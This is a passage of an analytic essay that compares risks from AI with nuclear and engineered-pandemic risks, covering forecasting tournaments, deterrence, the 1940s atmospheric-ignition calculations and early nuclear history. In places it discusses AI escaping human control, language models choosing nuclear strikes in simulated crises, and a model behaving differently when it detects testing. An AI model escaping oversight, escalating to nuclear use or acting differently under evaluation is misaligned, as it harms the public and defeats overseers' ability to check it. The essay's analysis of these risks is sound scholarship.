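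By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This counts against the superforecasters' view of AI, but it doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did better were neither more nor less worried about the long run.

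### What the numbers can bear

The tournament's forecasts are less precise than their decimals suggest. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.38% among all who took part, but 0.225% among those who also answered the follow-up survey. The wording of a question can change the answers far more. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, their answers were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. People used to working with probabilities would presumably shift less, but nobody measured how much less.

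Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, which might be a reason to trust the lower numbers. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

The ranking within each group is more reliable than the numbers, because a person who gives high or low estimates for one danger will probably do so for all of them. Both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. They disagreed about which danger was most likely to kill a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters chose nuclear weapons, while the experts on AI gave a higher estimate for AI than the experts on nuclear weapons gave for nuclear weapons. But the two sets of experts were different people, so their general outlook could account for some of the difference.

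### Newer forecasts

For a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The gap was much wider than in the tournament, as one would expect from that selection.

In June 2026 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years, according to *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* in the trade publication IDM. In 2022 the superforecasters had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%.

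Most of this difference could come from the word "catastrophic". The 2026 survey defined it as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The tournament defined it as the death of a tenth of humanity, now about 800 million people. A wave of cyberattacks that killed nobody could meet the survey's definition. The death toll at Hiroshima and Nagasaki was below both thresholds for deaths. Definitions also vary among forecasts of nuclear risk. The Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (2024), which polled 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, used a threshold of ten million deaths. The 2026 survey therefore shows that many experts expect serious harm soon, but not whether they have become more worried about extinction.

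### AI as a cause of nuclear war or a pandemic

The dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens may overlap, because AI could make a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely. Some of the forecasters in 2022 listed both among the ways AI might kill large numbers of people.

In February 2026 newspapers widely reported a study from King's College London in which language models made the decisions in simulated international crises. The models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues, however, that no government will give a model that decision. Leaders want to keep the power for themselves, American law calls for keeping a human involved, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

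The objection is right that the 95% describes how models behave in invented crises, with an authority that no state has given them, and is not the chance of a war. The figure may still be a reason not to ask such models for advice in a crisis. AI is already part of some systems that support nuclear command, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on a meeting of specialists.

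According to AI Frontiers, the greater danger is AI's effect on human decisions. Rivals who believe the leader in AI will win everything feel less secure and race harder. Fake images and overconfident analysis can mislead leaders about what an enemy is doing. Missiles that use AI to steer around defences could cut the time to decide on a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The specialists added that AI might find hidden missiles or submarines, which would tempt their owner to use them before losing them. They also thought better monitoring could reduce the risk, so the overall effect of AI on the chance of nuclear war is uncertain.

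For pathogens, the best-known evidence is a test of practical virology from April 2025. Its 322 multiple-choice questions, written with 57 virologists, cover problems that come up in laboratory experiments. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, now an old model, did better than 95% of the experts, who answered questions in their own specialities. The article argues that this raises the risk from pathogens by orders of magnitude, because hundreds of millions of people now have access to a skill once confined to a few hundred top virologists.

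That conclusion holds only if a lack of expertise was the main thing stopping attackers and good answers from AI can replace practice. Specialists quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) were divided. Some expected AI to help beginners and to extend what skilled people can design. Others stressed that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill and that results vary between experiments. They warned against assuming that impressive answers amount to real ability or that today's obstacles will last.

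These routes give a firmer basis for comparing severity than resemblance does. If AI helps to start a nuclear war, the simulations of nuclear war apply directly. But both groups of forecasters thought that a nuclear war would very probably leave survivors, so someone who expects AI to cause extinction has to explain what it would do beyond starting such a war.

The overlap also makes it easy to count the same catastrophes twice. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century, 1% for an engineered pandemic and 2% for an AI catastrophe. The AI figure includes 0.5% for a nuclear war caused by AI, 0.5% for a pandemic made possible by AI and 1% for everything else. Adding the three figures gives 7%, which is too high because it counts the AI-related war and pandemic twice. Ignoring the small chance of two separate catastrophes, the correct total is 6%, whether the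 forecaster counts that war and pandemic under AI or under the other two risks.

| Danger | Sorted by what kills people | Sorted by what sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 3.5% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.5% |
| AI | 1% | 2% |
| Total | 6% | 6% |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same in both columns, but AI looks as dangerous as engineered pathogens in one and four times as dangerous in the other. Sorting catastrophes by what triggers them is better for judging how much making AI safe would help, because safe AI would also prevent some wars and pandemics.

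The 2022 tournament allowed this double counting. It asked about deaths from "incidents involving nuclear weapons" and separately about extinction caused by AI, and a nuclear war started by AI fits both descriptions. Nobody can work out the size of the overlap from the published medians, because medians of separate questions don't have to add up. The superforecasters' figures for the separate catastrophes add up to about 8%, less than their 9% median for a catastrophe of any kind, although double counting should make the sum larger. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a new panel about a catastrophe from any source and about one "directly caused by AI". That wording narrows the overlap, but a forecaster must still decide whether AI directly caused a war that began with an AI system's false alarm.

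## Nuclear weapons and AI as sources of mass harm

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually want governments and companies to be as careful with one as with the other. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI could kill people on a vast scale.
2. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a technology that can do so.
3. People should treat technologies that could do similar harm with similar caution.
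4. AI therefore deserves about as much caution as nuclear weapons.

Few people dispute that nuclear weapons can kill on a vast scale. Hiroshima showed what one bomb does to a city, and people can use that and the number of warheads to estimate the harm from a larger attack. AI has caused no comparable disaster from which to extrapolate, so the claim that it could kill on that scale needs other evidence.

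The phrase "similar caution" also combines two claims, that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons and that the same precautions would work. Someone can accept the first without the second, and many critics of the comparison are actually objecting to the precautions.

### The case for comparing AI with weapons

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the best defence of comparing AI with nuclear weapons in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They accept that AI resembles electricity in how widely people can use it and the printing press in its effect on culture, but they think these comparisons leave out the danger to national security. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which also have peaceful uses and could cause mass destruction.

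They support this by describing how the harm might happen. AI could help terrorists make biological weapons or attack power and water systems, which once took the resources of a great power. A state could use it to build a missile defence good enough to block retaliation, or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's infrastructure. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would speed up every later military invention. A state that lost control of such a system while racing to build it would endanger every other state too.

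The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is stronger when it also includes biological weapons. A pathogen needs no uranium and copies itself, so being easy to copy doesn't set AI apart from every weapon of mass destruction. But the wider category is a weaker guide to severity. Chemical weapons killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, a small part of the war's dead. A cyberattack on a power grid could be terrible and still do far less harm than a nuclear war.

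Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American economic output, and that investment in training AI has doubled every year for nearly a decade. Spending on this scale is good evidence that people expect AI to be powerful, but much weaker evidence about how many people it could kill, since investors also put large sums into railways and medicines.

### A weapon or a general-purpose technology

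In early 2026 the US Department of War declared the AI company Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson explained the government's position by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. He argued that if a private company had built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had good reason to destroy it.

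The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel replied to Thompson in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that AI is closer to industrialisation than to a bomb, because it has thousands of uses across the economy and a bomb has one. By Thompson's reasoning, governments during the Industrial Revolution could have seized any factory. Free societies instead restricted particular weapons and uses, and Patel wants them to do the same with AI. He adds that the government could have bought from any of half a dozen competitors.

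This is a strong objection to government control of the whole technology, but a weak one to the claim about severity. Dwarkesh himself says that industrialisation produced aerial bombing, chemical weapons and the atomic bomb. A technology can have thousands of harmless uses and a few that kill millions. His remedy also assumes that a person chooses the harmful use. A law against cyberattacks gives people a reason not to launch them, but it does nothing about a system that its developers can't control.

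Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI is not a weapon. By contrast, the bomb remains the most important use of fission in international politics, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They concede that AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction, but are unsure whether that danger is real or hypothetical. In any case, they say, having more physicists with doctorates also helps a country build such weapons, yet nobody regulates degrees like weapons.

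Comparing AI with doctorates understates the change AI could bring. A university takes years to train one physicist, who may refuse to help a terrorist, while a company can run many copies of a model as soon as it has trained one. Uncertainty about whether AI gives attackers real help is the more serious challenge, because it applies directly to the claim that AI could kill on a vast scale.

Horowitz and Kahn also distinguish between having a technology and having a good version of it. Even a crude, old-fashioned nuclear bomb transforms a country's position in the world, whereas AI's value rises gradually with its performance, as it does for engines or aircraft carriers. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if whoever built it first gained a lasting lead, but consider this unproven. If AI improves gradually, there may be no single day on which everyone can see that it has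 become dangerous, and gradual improvement doesn't limit how much harm it could eventually do.

### Uranium, chips and copies

A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so inspectors can watch for those two steps. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has no such dividing line, because a model that helps chemists design a medicine could also help someone make a nerve agent. Governments also have a fair chance of noticing when reactors, fuel or scientists cross a border. But once a developer releases a model openly, anyone can copy it, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training.

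Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, since developers need large numbers of them to train the most capable models. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where these chips are and to keep them from terrorists and hostile states. Horowitz and Kahn doubt this can work for long. Smugglers have already taken chips to China, other manufacturers will probably catch up, and better methods let developers do more with fewer chips.

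The need for uranium hasn't fully prevented the spread of nuclear weapons either. One reader of the article, who said he had helped to establish the non-proliferation agreements of the 1970s and 1980s, pointed out that nine countries now have them. The sharper difference is that a state that has built one bomb needs more uranium for the next, while a developer that has trained one model can copy it almost for free. Controls on chips may slow the development of a dangerous model, but they do little to stop its spread once people can download it.

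The differences between AI and nuclear weapons weaken the case for modeling AI governance on nuclear institutions, which is the conclusion Horowitz and Kahn mostly care about. The differences don't make AI less dangerous than a bomb. If AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war, the ease of copying it would be a reason for more caution.

### Decisions that rest with one person

An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares this power with that of Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, who head companies whose models could eventually contribute to harm on a similar scale. She criticizes the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in general, but finds it helpful for showing the danger of giving single individuals so much responsibility.

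Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons, according to polling that Gibbons cites. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's authority to use them first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Shaw, Herzog and Potter say in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (*Arms Control Today*, 2026) that a laboratory's choice about releasing a model can directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction.

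A president who orders a nuclear launch intends to destroy the targets, whereas a chief executive who releases an AI model intends to sell it, and any deaths would come later from how other people used it. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay by two experts who found "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability in the nuclear world, where no government has ever put warheads on general sale.

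The president can prevent a nuclear launch by deciding against it. A chief executive may be able to cause harm by releasing a dangerous AI model, but holding it back may not prevent the harm, because a rival may release something similar a few months later. Requiring a second person's approval inside one company would therefore help less than it would in the White House.

The historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, worries instead that people find the comparison comforting because they remember that governments managed the nuclear arms race and the West won the Cold War. Many people who make the comparison, however, want to frighten others into acting. Tooze is still right that humanity's survival of one arms race is a poor reason to expect it to survive another.

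### Blast or winter

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack propose nuclear winter as a better model for AI than a sudden explosion. They argue that focusing only on an explosion risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous behaviour in the nuclear arms race. They say that while people wait for machines to take over, AI is already spreading disinformation and social media algorithms are deepening political divisions.

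In the largest simulated nuclear war, famine from nuclear winter kills roughly fifteen times as many people as the bombs do. Comparing AI to nuclear winter therefore implies far greater severity than comparing it to the blast, whether or not the writer intends this.

Scientists can model the chain of causes that leads to nuclear winter. Nobody has worked out a similar chain from disinformation and mistrust to billions of deaths, though it isn't hard to imagine one. Mistrust could leave governments unable to respond to a pandemic, for instance, and several such failures together could do more damage than any one alone. But someone would have to show how large each effect was, as climate modellers tried to do for soot. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack are more convincing when they warn that people who watch only for a single terrible event could miss harm that builds up slowly.

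### Why deterrence may not help

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, because enough of their missiles would survive, many of them in submarines. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction.

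Suppose a leader values a successful nuclear first strike at 10 points and the loss of the country at 1,000. Even a 2% chance of devastating retaliation means an expected loss of 20 points, twice the possible gain. A leader who makes this calculation will not attack. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the law professor Tallarita (2026) thinks the bomb has plausibly reduced the risk of another world war for this reason.

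Suppose the leader is racing to build a powerful AI system, values winning at the same 10 points and puts the chance of losing control at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is only 0.1 points, so going ahead looks sensible. If the true chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss is 50 points and going ahead is a serious mistake. A rival's threat to retaliate after the disaster can't correct that mistake, because the leader already stands to lose the country and doesn't expect it to happen.

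It is also unclear how anyone would deter the AI system. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, notes that nuclear security means controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. A system with its own goals might respond to threats, but nobody knows what losses it would try to avoid.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial answer with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a plan to deter states from entering an AI race, since entering a race is a human decision. Rivals could threaten to sabotage the training of a reckless state's models, launch cyberattacks on the project or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. To keep these threats from starting an accidental war, states would explain in advance how they would respond, open data centres to some inspection and build them away from cities.

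Such threats work only if rivals notice the dangerous project in time. In 1949, aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, but some American officials still refused to believe it. The Modern War Institute doubts that either side would have equally clear evidence of a rival's first superintelligent system. States might also overlook a project that seemed harmless until its developers lost control of it.

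Sabotage could itself lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and nobody can know how China or the Soviet Union would have responded if it had.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence that humanity would survive advanced AI. To the extent that deterrence prevented such a war, it did so by influencing people who could have chosen to attack. If the main danger from AI is loss of control, deterrence offers much less protection.

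### The fear that the air would catch fire

The people who built the atomic bomb once worried about an accidental catastrophe. In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of physicists at Berkeley. The group included Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller had been thinking about fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, since Enrico Fermi suggested in 1941 that a fission explosion could set it off.

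Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only at extremely high temperatures. Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might be hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air fuse. If the heat from each reaction set off more reactions, fusion could spread through the whole atmosphere. There was a similar fear about hydrogen in the oceans.

According to Nautilus, Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the atomic bomb project, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, even though he had reason to fear a German bomb during the war. People who say that a country must win the AI race at any cost would have to disagree with him or believe that the chance of extinction is very small.

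Bethe soon calculated that a fusion fire in the atmosphere would not spread. A fire spreads only if each burning patch gives off enough heat to light the next one. Fusion would heat the air, but the heat would pass to electrons, which would give off radiation. Most of that radiation would escape because air is transparent to it, so the burning air would lose energy faster than fusion produced it.

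In 1946, the year after the first nuclear test, three Manhattan Project scientists, including Konopinski and Teller, set out in report LA-602 the calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Where they were unsure, they deliberately overestimated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched. Even so, they calculated that the energy losses would be greater than the gains at every temperature.

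In the most extreme case, at around 100 billion degrees, the margin was uncomfortably thin, with energy losses only about 1.6 times gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any under consideration. In such a large fireball, radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a summary concluding that no chain reaction was likely to start at any temperature.

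The scientists called it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but said more work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and good experiments were lacking. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe, through its shock to the earth and the radioactive material it left in the air.

### Three in a million

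Compton's interview with Buck appeared in 1959. In the best-known version, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was greater than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science reports that the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated that figure in 1975. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, by the science journalist Horgan, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

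Both figures are small, but they matter because so many people were at risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance that all of them would die is equivalent, on average, to about 6,900 deaths, not counting the people who would never have been born.

It's doubtful that anybody calculated the probability of a bomb igniting the atmosphere. LA-602 compares energy gains with energy losses. If its physics is right, a bomb of the kind then planned had no chance of igniting the air, and the remaining risk was that the physicists had made a mistake. Bethe objected to Dudley's account and insisted there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. In 1946 he had called public concern about the question "very well taken" (Bethe 1946), and he told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Compton's number makes most sense as the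 largest chance of error he was willing to accept.

Even excellent physicists could misjudge the force of a nuclear weapon. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, a United States hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion.

### Whether anyone could do the same for AI

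In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called on AI companies to calculate the probability that a superintelligent system would escape human control. They named this probability the Compton constant. Tegmark hoped that if several companies reached similar answers, governments would feel pressure to agree on safety rules.

No calculation of AI risk is as firm as the one for the atmosphere. The closest figures are forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was more than a thousand times Compton's limit, and the experts' was ten thousand times. Those estimates cover many decades and many AI systems, while Compton was considering one test. More importantly, they are judgments, so nobody can check them line by line as a physicist can check LA-602.

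Companies could still borrow the method of exaggerating the danger. A developer could assume that a new model will try to escape, then try to show that it would fail because it lacks some necessary skill or access. That would resemble assuming that every nitrogen nucleus reacts and showing that the reaction still dies out.

Such an argument becomes harder to make as models improve. The physicists had equations for how fast hot air loses energy, but AI developers have no equation that predicts what a model will be able to do after more training. They have to test it, and the tests may miss something important. They would also have to make the argument again for each new model, and a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

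## How much warning the nuclear age gave

People had all four kinds of warning about nuclear weapons. Physicists made forecasts from early in the twentieth century. The demonstration, Hiroshima, came before the accidents and near misses, though one might expect it to come after them. By the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union already had tens of thousands of warheads between them.

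### A chain reaction without an element

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for London, read about the speech in a newspaper and was irritated. As he later told it, he was crossing a street when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction, and people could use the energy to run factories or make bombs.

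Rutherford's remark was more careful than its reputation suggests. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal" and of present knowledge. He was right about the method physicists were using at the time, which was to fire protons at lithium. So few of the protons hit a nucleus that the experiment used far more energy than it released. But newspapers dropped the qualification. The *Otago Daily Times* ran its story, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), under the words "A theory exploded".

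Szilard's forecast was also less well founded than its reputation suggests. He filed a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and asked for it to be kept secret. On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein shows that much of the patent concerns reactions in which carbon and beryllium exchange clumps of neutrons. Nobody had shown that such clumps existed, and Szilard had no evidence that any element behaved as his scheme required. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the patent in 1934. One reader objected that Rutherford had proposed such clumps in 1920, so the idea was less eccentric than it now looks.

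The discovery of fission in December 1938 provided the reaction that Szilard's idea had lacked. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realised within about a week of the news that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard's five-year lead had shrunk to a few days, although he was readier than anyone to act on the idea.

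### What Szilard achieved

Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing on chain reactions, so that Germany would learn nothing from them. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the danger of AI, recounts that Fermi first answered "Nuts!" and then explained that he thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

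Fermi reluctantly agreed to keep quiet, and so did physicists in Britain and Denmark. Joliot-Curie did not agree, and in April 1939 his team in Paris published a measurement showing that each fission released enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

Szilard had more success with graphite, which can slow neutrons in a reactor. He persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement of how well it worked. German physicists got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which came from a single source that the Allies could sabotage. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite and the Germans seem not to have noticed, so Fermi's silence may have made no difference.

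In 2015 Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, published a case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She examined whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced its risk, as people who worry about AI sometimes say. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings, which are mixed. Szilard made several important predictions that came true. His patent neither kept the idea from spreading nor interested the military. His campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that project fell far behind for other reasons.

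Szilard and Albert Einstein also wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt set up a committee, but Grace found no sign that it caused the later rush to build the bomb. Wellerstein told Grace that he doubted the timetable would have changed much if nobody had sent the letter (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*).

Szilard's case is therefore good evidence that someone can foresee a technology, but weak evidence that foreseeing it helps. It is also subject to selection bias, since historians have little reason to write about people whose alarming patents came to nothing. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* examines the suggestion that very few successful efforts began at least fifteen years before the expected danger, relied on a complicated prediction and had little feedback along the way. Szilard does not meet the fifteen-year condition, because he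 filed his patent only eleven years before the first bomb.

### A matter of pounds

Governments took more notice when physicists could say how much uranium a bomb would need. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons, or 13 tons with a casing to reflect neutrons back. No aircraft could have carried either amount. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Britain, estimated that a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, would need "something like a pound or two".

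In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls explained in a memorandum for the British government how a uranium bomb could work, and the government appointed a committee to check their reasoning. In July 1941 the committee reported that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb, dropped four years later, contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and exploded with the force of about 13,000 tons. The committee's estimate was within a factor of four of the bomb's actual power. Its cost estimate was much less accurate, since the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

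Frisch and Peierls warned that no shelter would protect people from an atomic bomb, and that the best reply to a German bomb would be to threaten to use one in return. They therefore urged Britain to start work at once. Warning that a weapon could decide a war also gives governments a reason to want it. Germany had given up a serious attempt by 1942, but the Allies did not know that. Einstein said after the war that he "would have done nothing" if he had known Germany would fail. Ord thinks the race was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

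All five major powers that tried to build a bomb had access to the same physics, but they responded very differently. A sound forecast did not ensure a quick response, even from a government with strong reasons to make one. The Soviet Union gave its programme lower priority when Germany invaded. The chairman of the American committee filed the British report away and did not show it to his scientists until an Australian physicist flew over from Britain to ask about it. The United States spent over a hundred times as much on the bomb in the last three years of the war as in the three years before.

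In June 1945 a group of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, wrote the Franck Report. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race, because the Soviet Union could make its own bomb within a few years. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the weapon to other nations in an uninhabited place first. Many others on the project also favoured a peaceful demonstration, according to the Nuclear Museum.

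A panel of four leading physicists reluctantly concluded that they could find no demonstration of the bomb that would make Japan surrender. Edward Teller suggested in July that using the bomb in war might frighten people into keeping the peace afterwards. Most of his colleagues expected it to do the opposite by setting a precedent. Ord suspects that both effects were real and doesn't know which was stronger.

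### What Hiroshima settled

After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, it was clear that the atomic bomb worked and that one aircraft could destroy a city. It was less clear how much this changed war. That March, American bombers had killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single raid with ordinary incendiaries. Ord thinks the first atomic bombs probably produced no more explosive power per dollar than TNT.

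The bombing of Hiroshima also did not show the worst of the danger. Within nine years the United States had tested a bomb a thousand times as powerful. Scientists did not propose the theory of nuclear winter until the early 1980s, so for nearly four decades people who knew what had happened at Hiroshima overlooked what may be the larger part of the harm from a nuclear war.

Hiroshima also gave no indication of how long the American monopoly would last. In 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised that other countries could catch up within four years. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, thought Soviet industry was far too backward for that, and compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. The Soviet test of an atomic bomb in August 1949 surprised most of American intelligence. Bush and Conant had been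 nearly right, but Groves's view had been more popular in Washington.

### Ten votes to none

In 1946, many officials and members of the public expected atomic bombs to wipe out cities in any future major war, but this agreement about the danger was not enough to control it. That March, a group of consultants including Oppenheimer drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. It proposed an international monopoly that would own the world's uranium mines as well as its dangerous nuclear plants. The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. Under their plan, if a country mined uranium for itself, the mining itself would warn other countries early, whatever reason the country gave.

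They also wanted to spread the plants over several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it before doing so. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he removed the veto that the great powers would otherwise have had over punishments, and he scheduled a survey of Soviet resources first, before the United States gave up anything comparable. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Joshua Williams, 2005).

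Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the veto would remain. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan and none voted against it. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block the plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown their bombers where to strike. Many American officials saw the bomb as a way to defend Europe cheaply and did not look more than a decade ahead. Stalin had committed to building a bomb and does not seem to have been very afraid of an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

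The two sides knew what one bomb could do to a city, but they did not agree about how dangerous an arms race would be. The combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. People who took the danger very seriously could support either world government or a preventive attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, known as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war while only the Americans had the bomb.

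The blogger Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted controls may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency is one example, but by the time it was founded in 1957, the two powers had thousands of bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe are wary of drawing many lessons from the outcome, since one large shock could have changed it. They recommend studying how the people involved formed their beliefs and plans.

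### Cuba and the bunker near Moscow

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and after thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

Historians have firm evidence for several dangerous moments. On 27 October 1962 a Soviet missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace the same day. American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons that they might have used against an invasion. Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary,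 learned of these weapons only in 1992.

What happened inside the submarine is less certain. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the captain ordered the torpedo readied because he thought war might have begun, then calmed down after talking to other officers. One of them, Vasili Arkhipov, has become famous as the man who prevented a nuclear war. But the story depends mostly on differing recollections from long after the event, and other Soviet submariners doubted that anyone came close to firing. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought it was much lower.

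On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

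Nobody seriously disputes the false alarm or Petrov's decision. People disagree about how near the miss was, because that depends on what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for ground radar to confirm the missiles. But relations between the two countries were very bad that autumn, and the leaders would have had only minutes to decide.

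Most people also heard about these events too late for them to serve as warnings. The false alarm became public in the 1990s, and Orlov's story became widely known in 2002. During the Cold War, voters and most officials judged the danger without knowing about some of its worst moments.

### Reading the danger from eighty quiet years

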